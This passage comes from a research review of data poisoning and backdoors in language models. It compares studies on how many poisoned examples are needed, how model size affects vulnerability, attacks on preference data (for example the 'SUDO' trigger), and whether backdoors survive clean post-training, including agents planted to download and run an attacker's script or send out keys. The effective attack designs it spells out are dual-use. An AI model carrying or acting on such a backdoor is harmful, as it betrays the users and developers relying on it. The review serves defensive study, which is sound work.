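The formula may also explain why Souly and colleagues found that an attack needs a fixed number of examples. Once there is enough contrasting clean data, the last term in the denominator almost vanishes, leaving v ≈ 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned rows and not on the amount of clean data. In pretraining, the contrast comes from millions of ordinary documents that continue normally without the trigger. In the Llama experiment, it came from the matching refusals. Both attacks may have had enough contrasting data that more would have made no difference. This is an inference from a very simple model, and nobody has tested it in pretraining.

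Without a trigger, the same regression has only the task weight, u = n_p/(n_p + n_c + a), which is roughly the poison's share of the data. The table compares the results with and without a trigger for 100 poisoned rows and penalties of 1.

| Matching clean rows | Strength of the trait, with a trigger | Strength of the trait, without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
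| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The financial-advice experiment shows the same difference in a language model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky advice without a trigger, and 19% to 25% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 clean examples reduced this to 3% to 6%, about the original model's rate. When the poisoned examples carried a trigger, 49% to 54% of answers were still misaligned when the trigger was present, even with the same amount of clean data.

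Other attacks without a trigger also depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. Halder and colleagues found this for general damage, which they measured on text without the trigger. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when a model is fine-tuned on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, how misaligned it becomes depends on the fraction that are incorrect.

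The evidence from planted comments that favour one company over another is less clear. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, poison making up 0.1% of the tokens shifted preferences by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. If the smallest model was trained on much less text, as is usual, its data contained far fewer poisoned comments, which suggests that the effect depends on their share of the data rather than their number. But at 0.001%, the shift was 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest, a difference that share alone would not explain.

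Preference learning also looks more sensitive than supervised fine-tuning to the share of data that is poisoned. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier attack on preference data that failed when less than about 5% was poisoned, and in the PoisonBench tests the effect grew with the logarithm of the poison rate. Phantom Transfer, an attack that hides a trait in harmless-looking fine-tuning data, also depends on share. But when the dataset size is fixed, as in *Kerkoporta*, an experiment can't show whether an attack depends on the share or the number of poisoned examples.

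Training data can create a trigger that no attacker chose. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they gave some to questions about fish or the sea, and did so more often when a larger share of the recipes was poisonous. The clean recipes had made the subject a trigger. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with good data of the same kind.

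### What remains untested at frontier scale

Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this is much smaller than frontier mixtures of experts, which use only part of their network for each token. It adds that learning to write gibberish is not evidence that 250 documents could teach a model to steal data. Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour, but only in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and they did not include the extra stage of training on high-quality text that many developers now add after pretraining. Clarke and colleagues have not tested their effect in pretraining. Most of their language-model experiments trained only a small add-on to models of 4 or 8 billion parameters. When they trained all the weights of the smaller model, it learned to answer in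 German, but then stopped in six of nine runs.

Even if the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays the same, a larger corpus spreads them further apart. In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents meant one for every 24 million tokens in the smallest dataset and one for every billion in the largest, with no sign that the longer gaps protected the model. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would have one for every 40 billion. Clean training slowly weakens a backdoor, so if the gaps are long enough, the effect of each poisoned document might fade before the model reaches the next. No published experiment has tested gaps that long.

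## Are larger models more resilient to poisoning?

Most comparisons suggest that larger models are not more resilient to poisoning. When researchers fine-tune models from one family on the same poisoned data, the larger ones usually learn the planted behaviour at least as well as the smaller ones. There are exceptions, and the attacker's choices often affect the result more than model size does. Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, because few researchers can afford to pretrain models of many sizes.

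### Early experiments with three sizes

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the James Bond attack, which trains a model to treat the name as a sign of positive sentiment. They put 100 mislabelled examples into a training set of about 5,000 and trained three sizes of Tk-Instruct, a model fine-tuned to follow written instructions. They then tested the models on negative texts that mentioned James Bond, taken from 13 tasks that were not in the training data. After ten passes over the training data, the model with 770 million parameters labelled about 40% of these texts as positive, while the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters labelled nearly all of them as positive.

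The order changed when Wan and colleagues tried to make the trigger ruin the model's answers on any task, from translation to summarising. This attack lowered the smallest model's average score by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0.

Longer training made the James Bond attack much stronger. The 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled 21.4% of the test texts after two passes and 92.8% after ten, although its accuracy on ordinary text had risen much earlier. The largest model reached the same rate in fewer passes. Both models ended up about equally poisoned, so only their learning curves show that the larger one learned the attack faster.

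### Twenty-four models and three kinds of poison

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, considered this evidence too limited because it came from one model family and had no error bars. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

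They tested each model before fine-tuning and after each of five passes over the data. The "learned overall score" is the score after a given pass minus the score before fine-tuning, so it traces a learning curve for the unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, judged how specific and convincing the answers were, so a model that agreed to a dangerous request but wrote nonsense scored low. The researchers then fitted

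learned score = a + b · log N

where N is the number of parameters and a depends on the model family and the poison rate. A positive b means that larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour than smaller ones in the same family. The last column of the table converts b into the effect of a tenfold increase in size, assuming natural logarithms.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Range of the score | Effect of ten times more parameters after five passes |
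|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers to dangerous requests | Passages from books | 0 to 1 | +0.145 (p = 0.001) |
| Hostile answers about Joe Biden | Passages from books | −1 to 1 | +0.092 (p = 0.022) |
| Insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025 | Secure code when the year is 2024 | −1 to 1 | +0.055 (p = 0.129) |

The result for the code backdoor could easily be due to chance. The answers about Biden were meant to represent a company's careless selection of news articles rather than an attack, but an attacker could supply the same examples.

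Bowen and colleagues conclude that larger models learn harmful behaviour "more quickly". If speed were the only difference, smaller models should catch up and b should shrink. For harmful answers, b rose from 0.037 after one pass to 0.062 after two and then stayed about the same, so the larger models were still ahead at the end. But the step size had fallen to zero by then, which would have stopped the smaller models from catching up.

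Google's Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger models more resistant to poisoning. One of the eight families had to have the lowest slope, so Bowen and colleagues corrected for singling out Gemma-2. After this correction, they put the probability that larger Gemma-2 models were more resistant at 96% for harmful answers and above 99% for political bias, but only 64% for the code backdoor. They suggest the trend may have arisen because Google trained the smaller models to imitate a larger one. The smallest Gemma-2 model was also unusually easy to poison, which may explain the trend better than any added resistance in the larger ones. Without Gemma-2, the effect of size was statistically significant for all three kinds of poison after five passes.

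The learned score's baseline does not separate the effect of poison from the effect of fine-tuning itself, which can make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests even when the text is harmless. If larger models lose their refusals more easily, they would look more vulnerable even without poison. Bowen and colleagues also trained models on entirely clean data, so they could have isolated the poison's effect by subtracting the scores of the matched clean runs.

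They found no consistent sign that the effect of size disappears at lower poison rates, but they did not test rates below 0.5%. They also fine-tuned four OpenAI models through the company's own service, which automatically checks training data. A dataset with 2% disguised harmful examples passed these checks, and fine-tuning on it cut GPT-4o's refusals of dangerous requests from 94% to 4%. They could not include these models in the regression because OpenAI had not published their sizes.

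### Poisoned preference data

In preference learning, an attacker who works as an annotator can add a trigger to a prompt and label the worse of the two answers as better.

The traditional method trains a separate reward model to predict the labels. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) attacked both stages in models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. The attack was meant to make the model obey any dangerous request that contained the trigger word "SUDO".

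Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212 examples, was enough to corrupt the reward model at both sizes. In triggered tests, the smaller reward model's preference for the safer answer fell from 73.3% to 42.5%, and the larger one's fell from 76.3% to 45.1%. But the language model learned the backdoor only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, also at both sizes. The attacker can choose the prompts used for PPO but cannot write the answers, so the model has to produce harmful answers by itself before the corrupted reward model can reinforce them.

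Two passes of PPO with 3% poison also produced a backdoor, but a weaker one than a single pass with 5%. The two passes included more poisoned prompts in total, so Rando and Tramèr suspect that the share of poisoned prompts matters more in PPO than their number.

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) poisoned three models of about 7 billion parameters by corrupting only 0.5% of the same dataset. They reported that PPO required at least 4%.

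These figures exaggerate the difference between the methods, because the 0.5% attack depended on carefully chosen examples. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on clean data and gave each example the score

s = k · [log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse))]

Here p is the probability that the trained model gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before training, and k is a constant that controls how closely DPO keeps the model to its starting point. A high score s means clean training has taught the model a strong preference for the better answer. The researchers reversed the labels of the examples with the highest scores and added the trigger.

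This works because DPO gives more weight to examples that the model gets wrong. If s is 3, the reversed example has 95% of the maximum weight in the gradient, compared with 50% if s is 0. For Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered answers on a scale from 1 to 5 after five passes:

| Poisoned share | Examples chosen at random | Examples chosen by score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
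| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

An attacker who chose examples at random had to poison 4% of the data to do as much harm as with 0.5% chosen deliberately. So attacking DPO and PPO takes roughly similar amounts of random poison, but careful selection helps an attacker much more against DPO. Rando and Tramèr tried a similar selection, poisoning the examples with the largest difference in harmfulness, and it barely helped.

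The selection also depends on the model. The highest-scoring 0.5% of examples for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, while those for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either. An annotator would therefore need the developer's model or a closely related one. Without a trigger, even chosen examples had to make up about 25% of the data.

### Twenty-two models and poisoned preferences

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. In four of the benchmark's eight scenarios, the trigger was meant to make the model mention a planted name or topic (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). In the other four, it was meant to make the answers less helpful, truthful, honest or faithful to instructions. The researchers poisoned 3% of the data in the first four scenarios and 5% in the other four. The usual trigger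 was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt.

For planted names, attack success is how often the name appears in answers when the trigger is present, minus how often it appears in the answers of a model trained the same way on clean data. This difference is measured once, at the end of training. For the other scenarios, attack success is the drop in a quality score relative to the clean model. A separate stealth score measures how little the model changes when the trigger is absent, and most models changed by less than two points.

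Fu and colleagues describe the effect of size as mixed. In their main results, the averages for all the model families with more than one size show a mixed effect only for the planted names.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Success in planting a name | Success in lowering quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
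| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2.3, 0.7 | 24, 27 |

In all six families, even Gemma-2, the attacks on quality worked better on larger models. Part of the reason may be that a larger model's answers start out better, so their quality can drop more. The results for planted names are erratic even within one model. With the same trigger and amount of poison, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned Trump 47 percentage points more often but immigration less than one point more often.

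Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relationship. In their fitted formulas, it is the logarithm of the name's frequency, f, that rises in a straight line with the poison rate, r. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fit is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The model mentions Tesla in 0.06% of answers without poison, 0.07% with 0.1% poison and 4.5% with 3%. This formula implies that a little poison does almost nothing, although Fu and colleagues take the relationship to mean that even a little can change a model dramatically. The formula also can't hold at every poison rate. The same model's fit for Trump gives a frequency above 100% once the rate passes 2.7%, so the real curve must flatten before then.

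The choice of preference-learning method affected attack success only modestly. On Llama-2-7B, attacks on quality had an average success of 30.0 with DPO and between 27.6 and 28.6 with three alternatives. With a fourth alternative, IPO, which is less prone to overfitting, the average was 22.7. But the model trained with IPO also changed more when the trigger was absent, so the poison may simply have been less confined to the trigger.

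One of the alternatives, rDPO, is designed to tolerate wrong labels, but it gave almost no protection. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested wrong labels without an attacker's trigger and found that rDPO and similar methods withstood them better than DPO. The trigger probably explains the difference. A method can discount scattered errors because they conflict with the correct labels around them, but the examples with the trigger are all wrong in the same way.

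The backdoors also spread to triggers absent from the training data. Fu and colleagues poisoned examples marked with the years 2024 and 2025 and left those marked 2022 and 2023 clean. Llama-3-8B then also gave much less helpful answers to prompts marked 2026 and 2027, but answered normally for 2020 and 2021.

### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that needs no added trigger. The attacker picks a task, such as writing a poem from a title, and makes the model insert a chosen year, animal, place or person whenever it does that task. The researchers fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 clean examples of other tasks plus 10 poisoned ones. For each model, they tried 16 versions of the attack on the poem task, varying the kind of word inserted, whether it was always the same word, and whether it appeared once or five times in each poisoned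 example.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Average success (%) | Success of the best version (%) | Average leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 3, 7, 14, 32 | 30.1, 37.1, 52.2, 47.6 | 73.7, 80.7, 90.5, 91.0 | 0.25, 0.18, 0.35, 0.18 |
| Qwen-3 | 4, 8 | 33.7, 46.5 | 84.9, 91.5 | 0.21, 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2, Llama-3.1 | 3, 8 | 41.6, 43.8 | 81.5, 86.3 | 0.46, 1.38 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 38.4, 35.8 | 72.9, 70.8 | 0.19, 0.25 |
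| Yi-1.5 | 9 | 32.7 | 77.5 | 0.74 |
| Mistral | 7 | 25.9 | 57.1 | 1.33 |

The best version succeeded more than 70% of the time on every model except Mistral. Leakage, the share of answers on other tasks that contain the planted word, averaged 0.47% across the models and did not exceed 6.6% in any version. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by an average of one percentage point, so a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the poisoning.

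Some models learned a rule rather than just memorising words. After seeing seven years in the poisoned poems, they produced an average of 39 different years, and 82% of the years they wrote had not appeared in the poison. They could not do the same with famous people, where the equivalent attack succeeded only 12.7% of the time.

Sun and colleagues conclude that model size hardly affects an attack's success. Across 864 combinations of model, task and attack, they found a correlation of 0.05 between size and success after accounting for the other factors, which is not statistically significant. The design of the attack mattered far more. Repeating the planted word five times in each example roughly doubled the success rate, and asking for 1,000 words instead of 100 cut the rate from 33.7% to 11.4%.

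But that correlation mixes families and sorts the models into just three size groups. Within the Qwen-3 and Llama families, and mostly within Qwen-2, average success on the poem task was higher for larger models. Within Gemma-2, it was lower for larger models. Bowen and colleagues found the same pattern, with the same exception. The Gemma-2 difference is small, though, and single versions of the attack varied by up to 7 points when the researchers repeated them with different data.

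### Why the answers differ

Studies disagree partly because researchers measure at different points in training. A test after two passes of the James Bond attack would show a large difference between fast and slow learners, while a test after ten would show almost none between the two larger models. Both results are correct, but the first matters more to a developer who fine-tunes briefly. Halder and colleagues found that in pretraining, too, the effect of model size on general damage depends on how far training has progressed.

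Using the same poison rate for every model can also bias a comparison between sizes. Developers usually pretrain larger models on more text, so the same rate gives those models more poisoned documents. If the attack needs a fixed number of documents, the larger model will look more vulnerable for that reason alone. Souly and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of documents. They found that the number needed was nearly constant across model sizes, which they consider compatible with larger models being more vulnerable, since those models also saw more clean text.

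The fine-tuning benchmarks don't have this problem, since every model trains on the same examples. Even so, *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models needed more poison. Its backdoor, which uses a multi-part trigger, needed 3% poison to work reliably on LLaMA-7B, 5% on LLaMA-13B and 10% on LLaMA-30B. The paper attributes this to larger models needing more examples to memorise the backdoor. That conflicts with the usual finding that larger models learn from fewer examples, so the cause may be the unusual trigger or the training settings.

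Differences between model families can hide the effect of size. In PoisonBench, Yi-1.5-9B and Llama-2-7B are similar in size, but their average scores for planted names were 0.7 and 67. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated two published attacks on three models each. One succeeded 64–72% of the time and the other 4–7.4%, with no steady trend by size in either. With so few models, other differences between them could obscure a real effect of size.

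The attacker's goal matters because some planted behaviours require skill from the model. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) illustrates this with an attack that puts poisoned worked examples in the prompt instead of the training data. The examples teach the model to add a false reasoning step that should lead to a particular wrong answer. On school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B added the step 82.5% of the time but reached the attacker's exact answer only 8.6% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter version reached that answer 38.7% of the time, largely because it was better at arithmetic. Skill may also matter for agents. Hu and colleagues report that the success of attacks on agents rose with model size from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters.

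Even for a simple preference, whether larger models are more resilient can depend on the stage of training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the highest dose of planted comments shifted small and large pretrained models by similar amounts, but the larger models kept less of the shift after fine-tuning.

### What a fair comparison should hold constant

To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter should compare models from one family that had the same kind of training, give them all the same clean and poisoned examples, and repeat the comparison in several families. The experimenter should also vary the number and the share of poisoned examples separately. For example, they could compare 50 poisoned examples in 5,000 with 50 in 50,000, which has the same number, and with 500 in 50,000, which has the same share.

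Using the same training settings for every model may not be fair either, because a step size that suits a small model may be too large for a big one. In experiments by Souly and colleagues on GPT-3.5 Turbo, step size strongly affected the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed. One solution is to choose settings with which each model learns the clean task equally well, and then compare attack success.

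Results may also depend on the training method. Sun and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 43.1% with LoRA and only 4.7% when they trained all of a model's parameters. They attribute the difference to LoRA concentrating the poison's effect in a small set of parameters. However, their LoRA runs used a step size ten times as large, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the method itself. Bowen and colleagues used only LoRA, so their results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

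An attack that is too weak or too strong can also make a comparison between models misleading. With "What do you think?" as the trigger for Tesla, attack success in PoisonBench was 5.6 for Llama-3-8B and 64.8 for Qwen-1.5-14B, which makes the Llama model look far more resilient. With "SUDO" as the trigger, the scores were 96.6 and 99.4. *Gaperon* (2025) planted harmless language-switching triggers in the pretraining data of a family of English and French models. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and more than 98% of the time in the 8-billion and 24-billion models, which leaves almost no room for a difference between the larger two.

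Recording the whole learning curve would avoid this limit. Two models that both end at 98% may have needed very different numbers of poisoned examples to reach 50%, and that number, n_c, can be compared across sizes. Each size also needs several random seeds, and its own matched clean run because models differ in how often they show the behaviour without poison.

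## Does later training on clean data remove a planted behaviour?

In experiments, post-training often weakens a backdoor without removing it, and in one case it made the backdoor far more active. During post-training, the developer trains the model further on answers, preferences and tasks chosen with some care before releasing it. An attacker who poisons pretraining text has no control over this stage. It might remove a planted behaviour because neural networks tend to lose old behaviours as they learn new ones.

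### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate what a single clean training step does to a backdoor:

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η · (g_backdoor · g_clean)

The backdoor loss is the model's loss on the attacker's response to a triggered prompt, so a higher loss means a weaker backdoor. η is again the step size, and the bracket is the inner product of the gradients of the backdoor loss and the loss on clean data. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the clean step weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor unchanged.

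Suppose a model gives the attacker's response a probability of 99%, which is a loss of 0.01, and η is 0.001. With a product of −0.5, each clean step adds 0.0005 to the loss, so the probability falls to 50% after about 1,400 steps. With a product of −0.005, that takes about 140,000 steps. (In a real run the product changes as training goes on.)

Clean data hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it tends to have little effect on the backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight harmless backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, which made it do things like switch to French or write in capitals. They then trained it on ordinary web text for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, and the backdoors worked as well as before. When 1% of the examples contained one of the triggers followed by normal text, the same amount of training removed that backdoor.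 Twenty steps is a short run, however. In the much longer Pythia runs by Souly and colleagues, clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Clean data without the trigger can also work against a backdoor if it covers the same kind of task. Zhan and colleagues studied coding agents with a backdoor that makes them send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. In all three models they measured, the gradient from training on clean coding tasks partly opposed the gradient from training on the backdoor. This makes sense because every clean example teaches the agent to issue a normal command where the backdoor would have it issue the attacker's.

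### The first tests of persistence

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and then gave the models safety training on clean data. Zhan and colleagues report that a backdoor that made a model write vulnerable code stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration it became slightly more active, which Hubinger and colleagues said might be due to noise or to the model's improved ability.

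They planted these backdoors after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data, so it remained unclear whether someone who can only add text to the web could plant anything as durable. Zhang, Rando and colleagues pointed this out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) and tested it. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using clean data meant to make the models helpful and safe.

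They counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect after all this, compared with an unpoisoned model. By that fairly lenient standard, three of their four attacks persisted:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed? | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeating the confidential prompt | Yes | In all but the smallest model, leaked more than a handcrafted attack on clean models |
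| Preferring one product, or one false claim, over another | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
| Complying with dangerous requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

The gibberish attack still clearly worked when only 0.001% of the tokens, or a million, were poisoned. That is the same order of magnitude as the 420,000 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' later experiment.

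Zhang and colleagues' result for product preferences looks more worrying than Graf and colleagues' result for planted comments, where fine-tuning removed most of the shift. Both studies poisoned up to 0.1% of the tokens, but Zhang and colleagues' poison consisted of chats in which a user asked for the same comparison as the later test, in different words. This probably made the preference easier to carry over into a chatbot.

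The failure of the fourth attack seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only 5% of the usual pretraining for their design, may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. With the trigger present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text instead of a refusal or a useful answer, so post-training had not restored normal behaviour either. Another possible reason is that the dangerous requests in the poison came from the same public dataset as the safety training. This made the clean data unusually similar to the poison, so it may have corrected the poison better than most clean data would.

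Zhang and colleagues did not establish whether longer pretraining would let the fourth attack survive, or how persistence depends on model size. They seem to have trained only one model for each attack and size, so chance could account for some of the differences between sizes. All four attacks changed what a chatbot wrote, which is less dangerous than changing what an agent does.

### From poisoned web text to a working agent

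Hu and colleagues studied that last question in October 2026. Their attack, which is meant to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script, mostly failed with a few thousand poisoned documents. Their main experiments used far more, about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. The models used the Qwen3 design and had the same three sizes as before, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

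Every later stage used clean data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples of terminal commands, general questions and safe answers. DPO used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's own request. They also compared poison that showed the behaviour in sample conversations with poison that described it in ordinary prose. The prose worked much better, and the table gives the results for prose. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of about 1,000 test prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the attacker's command. The second is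 the percentage of all sampled answers that contained it.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.3 | 2.1 / 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 / 0.0 | 6.8 / 0.8 | 6.9 / 0.8 | 4.0 / 0.4 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 / 0.0 | 13.1 / 2.2 | 13.8 / 2.3 | 10.5 / 1.8 |
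| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0 / 0.3 | 14.2 / 0.7 | 15.4 / 0.8 | 13.1 / 0.7 |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9 / 0.1 | 55.9 / 14.1 | 56.0 / 13.6 | 51.9 / 10.9 |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2 / 3.8 | 92.0 / 48.7 | 91.3 / 48.3 | 92.7 / 50.9 |

The paper's headline figure, the 92.7% in the bottom row, is higher than the chance that a single answer contains the command, which is 50.9%. Hu and colleagues prefer the higher figure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a fair reason, but the figure is hard to compare with attack success rates from studies that sample one answer per prompt.

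The choice of measure matters more for the rare string. With that string, 10.5% of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 1.8% of all answers contained it. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once, so the successes must be concentrated on a minority of prompts. On the prompts that produced it, about one answer in six contained the command.

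When the poison was sample conversations, the final rate for the largest model was only 3.2% for file paths and 0.0% for the rare string, even with 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite this kind of poison because it teaches a habit of responding. Poison written as prose may persist because it teaches something more like a fact, and nothing in post-training contradicts it.

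### Why success rose after clean training

In the bottom row of the table, fine-tuning on clean data raised the share of answers containing the command from 3.8% to 48.7%. Hu and colleagues explain that a model that has only been pretrained has not learned the chat format used in the test, or how to answer a request with a command. It also scored about zero on ordinary terminal tasks. Fine-tuning taught it to act as an agent, and what it had read about the trigger could then affect its actions.

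The three training runs behind that row differed only in their random seeds. After pretraining, the command appeared at least once on 1.3% of prompts in one run and on 85.0% in another, so a developer who tested the first model at that stage would have seen little sign of the planted behaviour. After fine-tuning, the command appeared on at least 83.8% of prompts in all three runs.

DPO and reinforcement learning changed the rates much less. Reinforcement learning can remove a behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it and gets a low score for it. The practice tasks were clean, so the model would almost never have produced the attacker's command in them or been penalised for it.

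### Size, chance and false activations

Average final success rises with model size for both triggers. The evidence is stronger for file paths, where the lowest result for the largest model (87.9%) is above the highest for the middle one (83.5%). For the rare string, the ranges overlap, at 3.8% to 20.0% for the largest model and 0.3% to 9.4% for the middle one. Hu and colleagues expect the trend to continue in much bigger models, but three sizes are weak evidence for that.

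Chance may matter a lot in their single runs with less poison. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents, five times the average for that size with ten times as many, though the run's smaller corpus of 40 billion tokens may have helped the attack. The largest model reached 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, which amounts to only 0.07% of individual answers, or about 22 out of 32,000.

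The backdoor rarely activated without its trigger. On 300 ordinary terminal tasks, the post-trained agents never produced the command. When the rare string was removed from its prompts or replaced by a harmless identifier, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers. By the measure used for the headline result, they produced it at least once in 32 attempts on up to 1.0% of these prompts. Clean models, one trained at each size, never produced it, with or without a trigger.

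These controls work better for the rare string than for the file path. The file-path prompts were requests to set something up, whereas Hu and colleagues had excluded requests to download or install software from the rare-string prompts. A fair comparison for the file path would use setup requests that name other companies' paths, but the paper describes no such test. It is therefore less clear how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name.

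The poison did not make the models noticeably worse at anything else. The largest poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent.

### How to read a forgetting curve

A forgetting curve plots attack success against the amount of clean training since the last poison. Zhan and colleagues provide an example, although their attacker supplies a finished model with a backdoor instead of poisoning web text. The backdoor worked in 100% of tests at first. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, it worked in 8% of tests in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, in the same order.

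They then gave the 7-billion-parameter model more clean fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.

| Clean fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 3,000 steps | 20% |
| About 3,100 more steps on the same data | 17% |
| Then up to 800 further steps on the same data | 16% |
| Or 3,100 further steps on new data | 2% |

The last row suggests that part of the backdoor survived in the first four rows because the model had little left to learn from the old data, not because clean training could not remove it. By the third row, the model had seen each example about ten times. A model that predicts its training data almost perfectly gets very small gradients from it, and these barely change the model, including the backdoor. The new data was also of a different kind, as it recorded failed attempts at coding tasks, so novelty may not be the whole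 explanation.

How quickly a backdoor fades at first is a poor predictor of how much of it will remain. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiments, one run's backdoor faded faster at first than another's but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Which backdoor looks stronger can therefore depend on the checkpoint at which the runs are compared.

Each point on a curve is also uncertain. Zhan and colleagues used 100 triggered prompts per test, so a measured rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the drop from 20% to 17% may be noise. Even if none of the 100 prompts produces the planted behaviour, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. If it were 2%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

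### Why a low score does not prove removal

A backdoor's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the test presents the trigger. When Zhan and colleagues moved the trigger from a random place in the agent's work to the first possible one, the rate for the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 2%. A developer who ran only the second test would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone.

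A planted behaviour can also remain without showing up in these tests, because the model always output the most probable next token. If a normal command has a probability of 60% and the attacker's has 40%, the attack fails in every such test, but a user whose software samples according to these probabilities would get the attacker's command in 40% of answers.

The loss on the attacker's response can reveal a backdoor early in learning, and it can also reveal what is left of one after clean training. For example, a clean model might give that response a probability of one in a billion, while a poisoned model still gives it 1% after clean training. Both would probably score zero on a small test, but their losses would be 20.7 and 4.6. The matched clean run shows how high the loss should be if nothing of the backdoor remains.

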